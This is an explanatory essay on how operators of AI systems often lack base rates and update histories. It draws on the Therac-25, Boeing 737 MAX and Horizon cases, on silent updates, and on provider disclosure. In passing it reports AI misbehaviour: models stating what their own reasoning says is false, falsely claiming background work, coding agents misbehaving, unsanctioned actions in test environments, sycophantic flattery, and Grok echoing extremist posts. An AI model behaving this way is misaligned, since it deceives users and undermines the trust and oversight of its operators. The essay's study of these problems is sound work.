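# When the people who run an AI system do not know how unusual its behaviour is

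## What does it mean not to know how unusual a system's behaviour is?

When an AI system does something unexpected, the people who work with it often cannot tell whether the behaviour is ordinary for that system or very rare. They also may not know whether it began with last week's update or whether the maker has known about it for months.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a registrar, a hospital doctor in specialist training, has a patient with a suspected stroke. The hospital's software reads the brain scans and recommends watching the patient and looking again later. The registrar follows the recommendation and the patient deteriorates. The registrar did not know that the company behind the software had retrained it four days earlier and that its recommendations for elderly patients had shifted. The case is meant to illustrate a gap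 in responsibility. The company can show that the software stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the registrar had usable knowledge of the change.

The registrar here is the *operator*, the person who works with an AI system, relies on it and has to step in when it goes wrong. A group of operators is a *crew*, such as the pilots on a flight deck or the people who share an on-call rota at a software company. The *provider* is the organisation that builds or serves the system and can change it. The *deployer*, here the hospital, is the organisation that puts it to use. One organisation can fill all these roles, as when an AI developer's engineers work with the developer's own models.

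People need a *baseline*, a record of how the system normally behaves, to call an event unusual. Its most important figure is the *base rate*, which is how often a given behaviour occurs per task, per run or per hour of use. *Fleet data* are records pooled from all copies or users of a system, and usually only the provider has them.

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes tests of whether further training on a given dataset gives a language model an odd habit. The original model may already show the habit occasionally, so the experimenters first measure a baseline. They sample four of the original model's answers to each test question, average the scores that a second model gives those answers, and compute a 95% confidence interval around the average. They attribute the habit to the dataset only if the retrained model scores above that interval. Different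 scoring models produce different intervals, so they never compare a score from one with an interval from another. People who run an AI system on a hospital ward usually have neither a baseline nor a consistent way to measure its behaviour.

### Unusual compared with what

Operators who call a behaviour unusual can mean different things. They may mean that it differs from the system's own past behaviour, as the stroke software's recommendations did after retraining. They may mean that it differs from what other copies or comparable systems do. Two hospitals can get different results from the same product because, as Ferrario and Hatherley note, local data flows, update schedules and implementation choices differ. Or operators may mean that the provider never intended the behaviour, however often it occurs.

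A behaviour can be unusual by one comparison and normal by another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Nobody intended this, and it was a change from earlier models, but two colleagues who compared their copies of the same model might have found nothing odd. A behaviour can also be unintended but normal for the system. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how often OpenAI's models misbehave in real ChatGPT conversations, including how often they present something as true although their own written reasoning indicates that it is not. They found 322 such answers per 100,000 with GPT-5.4, about one in 310, and 268 per 100,000 with the earlier GPT-5.2. A user who notices one may well be shocked,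 even though the earlier model gave such answers too.

Each comparison needs a different record, and different parties hold these records. A deployer that keeps logs can compare the system's behaviour with its past behaviour at that site. Only someone who can see several sites can compare copies of the system. The provider knows how it intended the system to behave, but others know this only as far as the provider has published its intentions.

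### How the information fails to arrive

Ferrario and Hatherley describe three ways in which information about a change to a system can fail to reach the people who rely on it. They are writing about *update opacity*, users' inability to say why a system now gives a different output for the same input. These categories apply equally well to base rates, since an operator can lack a base rate even for a system that nobody has updated.

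Sometimes the information does not exist in usable form because nobody recorded or kept the necessary data. Even with the raw text, someone must decide what to count. A news report, *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings*, describes how a safety researcher asked for "goblin" and "gremlin" to be included in an analysis of the chatbot's verbal habits. OpenAI had figures only after that, and they showed that use of "goblin" had risen 175% and "gremlin" 52% after the release of GPT-5.1.

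In other cases the information exists but the operator cannot get it in time, or at all. It may be buried in technical documentation, scattered across departments, or delivered after the decision. Often it never leaves the provider. Williams and colleagues say that the strongest evidence about how a model will behave in use comes from private production data, which only AI developers have. Users sometimes discover part of this information by accident. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people found a standing instruction in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, telling GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning goblins and other creatures unless they were relevant. They could infer from the instruction that OpenAI knew of the habit, which the company later explained publicly.

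Information can also be available and correct but still not help the operator, because it is too detailed, abstract or technical for their role and the time they have. A clinician who is allowed to read the update documentation, for example, may have no realistic chance to do so during acute care.

Distinguishing these failures matters because fixing one may not fix the others. More logging doesn't help a registrar who has only minutes to decide, and a well-designed on-screen warning has no information to show if nobody has counted how often the behaviour occurs.

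### One site and the whole fleet

The people who run an AI system can build a baseline for common behaviours without the provider's help. *Wink* (2026) used automatic classifiers to study coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software over many steps. About 29% of the 42,920 trajectories, or records of an agent's steps in real user sessions, contained misbehaviour. At that rate, if sessions are independent, a developer has about a 97% chance of encountering at least one case in ten sessions, and will learn that misbehaviour happens if they recognise it.

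Rare behaviours are much harder to assess. Suppose a hypothetical system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing some fault on each task, and a site has run 300 tasks. The chance that the fault has never appeared there is (1 − 1/10,000)^300, or about 97%.

From 300 clean tasks, the crew can estimate an upper limit on the true rate p. By convention, the limit is the value of p at which the chance of n clean tasks in a row is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this *rule of three*, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for an event's rate is about 3/n after n tasks without the event. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged fellow surgeons to use the rule, for n above 30, when claiming series of endoscopic operations with no deaths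 or even no complications.

For the invented site the limit is 3/300, or 1%, a hundred times the true rate, so the clean record rules out very little. Even if the fault occurred once in 200 tasks, 22% of such sites would see no case in 300 tasks. The site would need 30,000 tasks without a case to show from its own record that the rate is probably no higher than once in 10,000. If 300 tasks are a month's work, that would take more than eight years, and by then the provider may have changed the model, perhaps through a *silent update*, a change to its behaviour that the provider does not publicly disclose.

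A provider with 10 million tasks in its fleet data has seen about 1,000 cases, assuming it can recognise them. That is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 6%.

Now suppose the site meets its first case on task 301. One case in 301 tasks is compatible, at the same 95% level, with any rate from about 1 in 12,000 to about 1 in 54. The crew cannot tell whether it has seen a known fault, a fluke or the start of something new. At 300 tasks per site, 10 million tasks come from some 33,000 sites, and nearly 1,000 of those have seen the fault, almost all of them exactly once. Only the provider is in a position to notice that these crews are all seeing the same fault.

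The invented rate is close to a real one. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 falsely told users it was working on something in the background in 8.3 of every 100,000 replies, or about one in 12,000.

Fleet data have gaps too. The roughly 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in that study exclude enterprise customers, Codex, and the API that other companies use to build the models into their own products. The published rates therefore don't cover uses such as a hospital's software built on the API. The rates also often varied more during a single model's deployment than between models, although OpenAI was changing the models' instructions during that time, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

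The provider can miss very rare failures too. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Before release, the provider has even less to go on, and its position is similar to the small site's. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They therefore measure how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour over repeated tries, and extrapolate from the ten queries most likely to produce it. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it is probably too coarse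 for a crew deciding whether to worry about one event.

Even if providers published their numbers, an average over the fleet might be wrong for a particular site, which I think is the harder problem. *Propensity Inference* (2026) reports tests of several models for unsanctioned behaviour in eleven simulated environments. Claude Opus 4.5 showed it in 6% of all runs, with rates of 14% in one environment, 6% in another and no cases in the other nine. The rule of three applies here too. One of the nine had only 182 runs, so a true rate of up to 1.6% there would be consistent with seeing no cases. In drug safety, Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) warn in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that an average effect across all patients can mask important differences between groups.

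In the invented example, the fleet's rate of once in 10,000 could arise if the behaviour occurred once in 100 tasks at one site in every hundred and never at the others. A crew at an affected site should expect three cases in its first 300 tasks. If the provider told that crew it had witnessed a one-in-10,000 event, the figure would be correct as a fleet average but would mislead the crew about its own site. The crew needs the rate under conditions like its own, which the provider can supply only if its records include those conditions.

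### Knowing the rate and knowing the reason

Not knowing how unusual a system's behaviour is differs from not understanding how a model arrives at its answer. The second problem has a large research field, usually called explainability. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, describes explainability as backward-looking information about the logic, process, factors or reasoning behind a system's actions.

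An operator can have either kind of knowledge without the other. Someone who has read OpenAI's figures knows that a false claim of background work appears in about one in 12,000 replies, but may not know what in the model produces it. In the stroke case it could easily be the other way round. With a perfect explanation, the registrar would know which features of the scan led to the recommendation, but not whether the same scan would have led to the same recommendation a week earlier, or how many other elderly patients had received a similar one since. Ferrario and Hatherley similarly point out that explanation methods mostly deal with the model's current decision, not how one version of the model relates to the next.

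The National Academies committee counts predictability as part of transparency, and cites research suggesting that operators should also be able to see a system's history and its general reliability at a task. Operators need this information for *calibrated trust*, which is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the situation. Such information may also be easier to use under pressure than a long explanation. The committee observes that people generally cannot absorb extensive explanations when their workload is high, but the rate of a behaviour and a note of whether the provider already knows about it would fit on one line of a screen.

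## What happened when crews were not told how their machines behaved?

Three cases show what operators do when they are not told how their machines behave: a radiation machine in the 1980s, an airliner in 2018 and 2019, and the accounting system of Britain's post offices. None involves modern AI, but they are useful because investigators and courts later obtained the makers' internal records and could compare what the makers knew with what they had told the people using the machines.

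### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with beams of electrons or X-rays. Its provider, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven machines, five in the US and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, regulators' files and letters.

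The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. The patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician said this was impossible. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. He asked AECL whether the machine could fire its electron beam without spreading it out, and three days later the company's engineers told him it could not.

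Seven weeks after that, the machine in Hamilton, Ontario, overdosed a second patient. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a bad switch. It wrote to four American users, asking them to visually check the position of a component before each treatment. Leveson and Turner note that AECL did not mention an injured patient in the letter. After modifying the machines, AECL told hospitals that, by its analysis, the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. It also admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could only suspect the cause.

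In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after treatment. The staff considered chemotherapy as a cause, X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, and wrote to AECL. On 24 February 1986 AECL replied with two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused the damage, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries to other patients. By then AECL had investigated the Hamilton accident, and the Marietta patient had sued the company. The hospital attributed the injury to "cause unknown". Its physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed in an overdose because AECL had claimed an improvement in safety, a claim it had passed on without mentioning the injury that prompted it.

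Less than a month later, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, corrected the entry and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the centre's manuals did not explain. According to the display, the patient had received 6 of the planned 202 units of radiation. The operator was used to harmless stoppages (a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days), so she pressed the key to proceed. The beam struck the patient a second time as he was getting up to find help.

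AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not make it fail. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said he asked them about other overexposures and that they told him AECL knew of none. They suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found none, and the centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later it overdosed another patient, who died within three weeks. The first man died five months after his accident.

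Nobody could have foreseen the danger from the centre's own record. It had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident, and by the rule of three, a clean record of that length is compatible with an accident rate of up to 0.6% per patient. AECL, however, had now received complaints or questions from four hospitals about the machine, and only eleven of the machines existed.

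Hager took the machine out of service after the second accident and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They eventually found that the fault depended on how fast the operator typed, and AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and if the operator began and finished a correction within that time, the software could miss it. The screen and the turntable then followed the corrected entry, while the beam kept its X-ray settings, which use some 100 times the current of electron treatment. The intense beam also saturated the dose sensors, so the display showed too little radiation.

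If AECL had told Hager in March about Hamilton, Yakima and the Georgia lawsuit, he would have had good reason to do then what he did in April, and the centre would probably not have used the machine on the second patient. With the first Tyler patient, a warning might have stopped the operator from pressing the key again, but the first burst may already have done fatal damage.

AECL's next letter told users to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the key's contacts open. The FDA rejected the letter because it described neither the defect nor the hazard, and required a new one. When the machine's users first met that summer, everyone present complained about the lack of information. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL's representative replied that the company did not want to spread rumours.

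News that spread informally did help. Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, had an older model, the Therac-20. For as long as his centre had owned it, its fuses and breakers had tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it, sometimes three times a week, and then the failures would stop for months. They seemed like a nuisance until he heard about the Therac-25. He then experimented with the students' unorthodox ways of editing and traced the failures to the same software error.

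### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered passenger service in May 2017 with a new flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like the previous 737 when close to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. Sensors on either side of the nose measure the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor showed too steep an angle while the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the aircraft's nose down. If the reading stayed high, MCAS could push the nose down again. Pilots could stop it with two cutout switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser's controls.

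The fullest account of what Boeing knew is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Its language is often prosecutorial, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews.

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a faulty replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the false readings set off MCAS and the pilots struggled to hold the nose up. A third pilot, travelling in the spare seat on the flight deck, recognised what was happening and told them to use the cutout switches. They flew on and landed safely.

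In the maintenance log, the captain then recorded warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a warning light about pressure in the control system. He did not mention that the stabiliser had moved by itself, that the stall warning had shaken the control column, or that the crew had used the switches. Everything he recorded had appeared as a message or a light. The manual gave him no name for the behaviour that mattered most, which may be why he left it out. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), connects this incomplete entry with the failure to repair the aircraft.

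The next morning, another crew flew the same aircraft on Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. With one more line in the log, these pilots could have learned what the third pilot had known the night before, and the engineers in Jakarta might have kept the aircraft on the ground.

Boeing could have told every crew much earlier. In 2014 its staff described MCAS to Southwest Airlines in two slides of a training presentation. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that allowed MCAS to act at lower speeds. A few hours later Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual, on the grounds that it worked only far outside normal flight. The FAA agreed. The House committee could not establish whether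 anyone had told Forkner about the redesign, so he may have been relying on a description that had gone out of date that day.

Even inside Boeing, some people did not know of the danger. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 repeated this finding and gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The committee found no sign that Boeing had given this information to the FAA, airlines or pilots. The chief project engineer of the 737 MAX said in his interview that he had not known about the test. He also had not known, when he approved MCAS, that it depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

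Crews were also not told that a warning they thought they had did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft. The *AOA Disagree* alert, standard equipment on every MAX, was supposed to light up when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. In July 2015, while fixing a different display problem, a supplier changed the software so that the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack dial. Boeing tested and accepted the fix without noticing this side effect. Fewer than 20% of the aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had the dial.

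Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017, three months after the aircraft entered service, and decided to wait for a software update planned for 2020. In October 2017 an employee argued in an email that pilots needed a bulletin about what they might be missing. Boeing prepared a notice to airlines but never sent it. In August 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual that still described the alert as working. By the time of the crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

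On most of these aircraft the alert did not work, so when it stayed dark it would have wrongly suggested to pilots who trusted it that the sensors agreed. Boeing maintained that the alert was supplementary and did not call for any particular crew action. That may be true, but with a notice that the alert was missing, pilots and mechanics would have known not to rule out a bad sensor, even though the notice alone would not have identified it. The committee thought that a working alert could have led the Denpasar crew, and then the maintenance staff, to the fault before flight 610 left.

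### Horizon

The third case involved Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran for the Post Office. Its operators were sub-postmasters, mostly self-employed people who ran local branches. The Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls in their accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people based on Horizon's figures, most of them in prosecutions that the Post Office itself brought.

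Many sub-postmasters have said that when they rang the Post Office helpline about unexplained shortfalls, staff told them nobody else had the problem. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, described a shortfall of about £2,000 that doubled while she followed the helpline's instructions. Post Office staff told her she was the only one. She pleaded guilty to false accounting, and the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams heard many similar accounts.

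Fujitsu's support staff had meanwhile been recording faults in a *Known Error Log*. Mr Justice Fraser examined these records in his High Court judgment of December 2019, *Bates v Post Office (No 6: Horizon Issues)*, and found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts on many occasions. In 2006 a Fujitsu engineer wrote that one fault, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, had been around for years and affected a number of sites most weeks. Even this rough base rate would have meant a great deal to a sub-postmaster who believed that she must be to blame.

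The Post Office, which deployed Horizon, also knew about some of these faults. In 2010 its staff met Fujitsu staff to discuss an error that had affected about 60 branches. According to the meeting notes, the risks if the problem became widely known included damage to confidence in Horizon and to court cases in which branches were disputing its data.

Without this information, sub-postmasters tended to suspect themselves or their assistants. Some paid the missing money out of their own savings. Telling them that a known fault could produce false shortfalls would have given them grounds to dispute the debt and given defence lawyers something specific to ask for, even though it would not have corrected the accounts.

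### Were design, training and management the real causes?

Leveson and Turner warn against explaining an accident by a single cause, and in two of these cases there is a strong argument that design mattered more than disclosure. The Therac-20 contained the same software error that killed the Tyler patients, but it injured nobody because independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on. AECL left such protection out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Safer hardware would have protected patients even if no operator had known how the machine behaved.

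Disclosure also had limits. By January 1987 AECL had sent out the second notice about Tyler, and users had discussed the accidents among themselves, but the machine in Yakima still overdosed another patient because of a different software error. An AECL manager said that changes planned after Tyler, but not yet installed, would have prevented it. This time the company called users with detailed instructions nine days after the accident, which probably reduced the danger elsewhere.

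After the Lion Air crash, Boeing issued a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings, and pilots learned that MCAS existed. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which became the second 737 MAX to crash. All 157 people on board died. Ethiopia's preliminary investigation found that the crew had used the cutout switches but still could not regain control. Knowing about MCAS was not enough to save the aircraft, at least once it was low, fast and badly out of trim.

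Euronews (2019) summarised the final Indonesian findings on flight 610 as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. According to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, investigators also thought that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults, and found 31 pages missing from that October's maintenance logs. They identified nine factors. Their chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, said that the crash might not have happened if any one of them had been avoided, as Antara News' *Benang kusut penyebab jatuhnya Lion Air JT 610* reports. If he was right, it makes more sense to ask which factor would have been cheapest to remove than which was the main cause, and a log entry or a bulletin costs far less than a redesign.

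Training also depends on disclosure. An airline cannot train pilots to handle a function that its manuals do not mention, and it has no reason to practise the emergency in the ten-second test if the manufacturer does not disclose that test. The House committee's staff acknowledged that Boeing had no duty to share it but concluded, as quoted in Business Jet Traveler, that the episode "argues strongly for a disclosure requirement". Congress wrote such a requirement into law later in 2020.

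In the Horizon case, silence comes much closer to being the main cause. The faults produced false debts, which an honest supplier and customer could have cancelled. Those debts led to prison sentences because the Post Office kept insisting that the figures were reliable. Its management was certainly to blame, but a large part of what it did wrong was withholding what it knew.

### Surprise among crews who have the manual

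Pilots are among the most thoroughly trained operators of automated systems, and they normally have detailed manuals. They still experience *automation surprises*, which are unexpected actions by the automation. One common source is *mode confusion*, in which an operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another, so it responds to an input or situation differently than the operator expects.

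On the Airbus A320, one knob sets either the angle of a descent or its speed, depending on the mode. An entry that a pilot thinks of as "33" can mean a slope of 3.3 degrees or a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which is about four times as fast at a typical approach speed. The display shows which mode is active, but a busy pilot can miss it. MCAS also depended on a mode. It could not act while the autopilot was on, so a pilot who switched the autopilot off to deal with strange readings met one of the conditions for MCAS to activate.

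In ordinary mode confusion, the correct information is available, but the crew does not notice it or does not work out what it implies in time. In the Tyler accidents, however, the Therac-25's screen showed electron treatment while the beam had X-ray settings, so reading the screen more carefully would not have helped the operator.

How often this happens is hard to measure, because pilots can report in a survey only the confusions they noticed and remember. If, for illustration, a pilot noticed two a year and made 400 flights in that time, that would be one in every 200 flights.

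At that rate, a pilot has one such event about every six months and can easily blame it on a lapse of attention. An airline with 1,000 pilots would have about 2,000 events a year. If the pilots reported them, the airline could see whether the same mode kept surprising people.

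## How can a deployed AI model change without its operators knowing?

When a provider serves an AI model over the internet, the operator has no copy of it, so the provider can replace or adjust the model between one request and the next and keep the same name. This can happen even more easily than the change to Boeing's *AOA Disagree* alert, which a supplier disabled while fixing something else. Pilots went on using manuals that described the alert as working.

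### What lies behind a model's name

A user's request passes through several parts of a system, and changing any of them can change the answer. The central part is the model's *weights*, the numbers, often many billions of them, that it acquired in training. Further training changes the weights, which can affect any kind of conversation, including kinds the training did not target.

Providers also decide how precisely to store the weights and calculate with them. Rounding the weights to fewer digits, called *quantization*, saves memory and computing time but can change the model's answers. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines companies that host other developers' models. Among them, Together AI discloses that it runs OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq runs the same weights without disclosing the precision.

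The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Codex's instruction to avoid goblins was one of these. Because the system prompt is ordinary text, an engineer can change it in minutes.

*Safety classifiers* are programs, separate from the model, that check requests and answers and block some of them. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default and OpenAI's own programming interface (API) does not, so the same request can get an answer through one and a refusal through the other. OpenAI reports that the hacking safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, released in summer 2026, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and that they hinder some harmless users. A security engineer who suddenly starts getting refusals cannot easily tell whether the model has become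 more cautious or a filter has blocked the request.

Many systems also use *retrieval*, searching documents or the web and giving the results to the model along with the question. A new search index can change the answer even if the model stays the same. *Routing* determines which server, or which of several models, handles a request. A provider's chatbot and its API can differ in all these respects while showing the same model name. Abraham and Bucknall note that regulation mostly concerns the weights, although many changes happen elsewhere in the system.

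### Names that stay while the model changes

A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An *alias*, such as gpt-5, is a stable name that the provider can switch from one snapshot to another. Operators cannot always tell from a name which of the two it is. For example, Anthropic has also used names without dates for fixed snapshots of its Claude models since the 4.6 generation.

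The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall found that the model behind that name changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months, or roughly one every two months. A site that runs 300 tasks a month would complete about 600 on each version. By the rule of three, a version with no faults in 600 tasks could still have a fault rate of 0.5%, and the site has to start counting again when the next version arrives.

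DeepSeek listed these releases in its public notes, so an operator who read them could know the model had changed. When scoring, Abraham and Bucknall count an update as silent unless a disclosure ties the change to a named version and a date. A vague announcement of "improvements" would not be enough. An unannounced change to a safety classifier also counts as silent, even if the model's weights stay the same.

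Update opacity is a broader problem, because users may be unable to explain a changed answer even when the provider fully announced the update. A bank may learn from release notes that its model changed in March, but not why the model now rejects a loan application it would have approved in February. After a silent update, the bank doesn't even know there are two versions to compare.

A language model's words are usually generated partly at random, so an operator who gets two different answers to the same question may be seeing an update or just chance. Setting the model's *temperature*, which controls this randomness, to zero reduces the variation but does not ensure that the same snapshot will be in use next week. Telling an update from chance takes repeated tests and statistics.

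Operators can avoid many surprises by using a snapshot instead of an alias, but only while the provider keeps the snapshot available. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock, listed it until 10 September. Two hospitals using the model could have faced deadlines 143 days apart, depending on where they bought it.

### What providers disclose

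To measure disclosure, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on 29 questions. One rater scored the companies using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not independently rescore the companies. Abraham and Bucknall also rated seven hosting companies on four other questions.

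The nine providers averaged 16.4 of 37 points, or 44.4%, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Meta's API was open only to some customers during part of the study, so its score may partly reflect what the rater could not check. The scores measure only what outsiders can see, so a provider with careful internal records could still score low.

All nine providers expose version identifiers, and five document a way to keep a version from changing. Only two publish a list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. Eight keep a public changelog, but these cover launches and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour, and only two providers flag changes that affect safety.

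None of the nine lets an outsider match the model that answers a request to the safety evaluation that supposedly describes it. OpenAI published a *system card* for GPT-5, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known risks at release. The card includes results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but API customers choose among dated snapshots, and OpenAI does not identify in the card which of these it tested. Anthropic came closest, stating in its card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot, although some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. Customers still have to take Anthropic's word that its servers are running that snapshot with the same prompt and filters.

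Seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, so a lack of testing doesn't explain this. A stronger link between test results and the model on offer is also technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a *content hash*, a code calculated from the contents of the files, so that changing even one character produces a different code. Someone who tests a model there can write down the hash and later check that the version on offer is identical. A large chatbot would be harder to label because the hash would have to cover prompts, filters and routing rules that may change every week. A separate hash for the weights would still show whether the weights had changed.

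Independent testing could make up for some of what providers don't disclose, but six of the nine have terms of service that restrict such testing or plausibly could. Cohere, which earned the highest percentage of its applicable points, explicitly prohibits benchmarking.

### One name, two behaviours

Seven of the providers run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. Model names can be confusing even when a provider announces a change, as OpenAI did with an update in August 2026.

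On 6 August OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into the Chat part of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the new version gives shorter and more direct answers, makes fewer factual mistakes, and offers a correction when agreeing would not help. OpenAI did not change the version in Codex and in ChatGPT's Work section. The system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), calls the two versions "August" and "July", but both are GPT-5.6 Sol. A programmer who learns in Chat that Sol will point out a mistaken assumption may expect the same in Codex, which still runs the earlier version.

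The card is of limited use for comparing the July and August versions. It gives scores for both on two biological design tests, where they differ slightly (for example, 7.6% for July and 5.27% for August on predicting which proteins bind). For factual errors and disallowed content, OpenAI compares the August version with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in Chat. OpenAI ran the hacking tests on near-final versions of the August model, and did not rerun its tests of AI self-improvement because the July version had similar capabilities and had scored below the threshold. These choices are reasonable, but readers have to check which version produced each result.

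The same document shows how much a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant in deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm. The original version kept to OpenAI's safety policy in 83.9% of its messages, the May update in 85.2% and the June update in 96.7%, so the share of unacceptable messages fell from about 16% to about 3%. A counselling service that had tested the original version would now have a badly outdated picture of the model. OpenAI warns in the card that its scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those it published at launch.

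### Changes that providers explained afterwards

Providers sometimes explain a change after users have complained. These explanations suggest that people take longer to notice a change that is subtle or affects only some requests than one that is bizarre and affects everyone.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users in public on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone altered its system prompt without authorisation. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that Grok kept bringing up ‘white genocide’ for a few hours, even when a baseball podcast asked it about a player's statistics. The press covered the replies before xAI explained them a day or two later. The person responsible had bypassed xAI's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized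 modification'*. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for another incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

In the statement VentureBeat quotes, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change. This did not prevent the next failure, which began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when an update to other code brought obsolete instructions into the system and Grok started echoing extremist posts by X users. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the company noticed the next morning and that the update was live for 16 hours. In the apology reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI thanked users for helping to identify the problem and explained that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. An operator who checked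 only the model's version would therefore have found no change.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company took about three days to recognise that something was wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, none of the pre-release tests measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company went ahead.

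By Sunday, OpenAI knew from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours. Within about five days, users had the old model, the new model, the new model with a different prompt, and the old model again, all called GPT-4o. OpenAI published its full explanation on 2 May.

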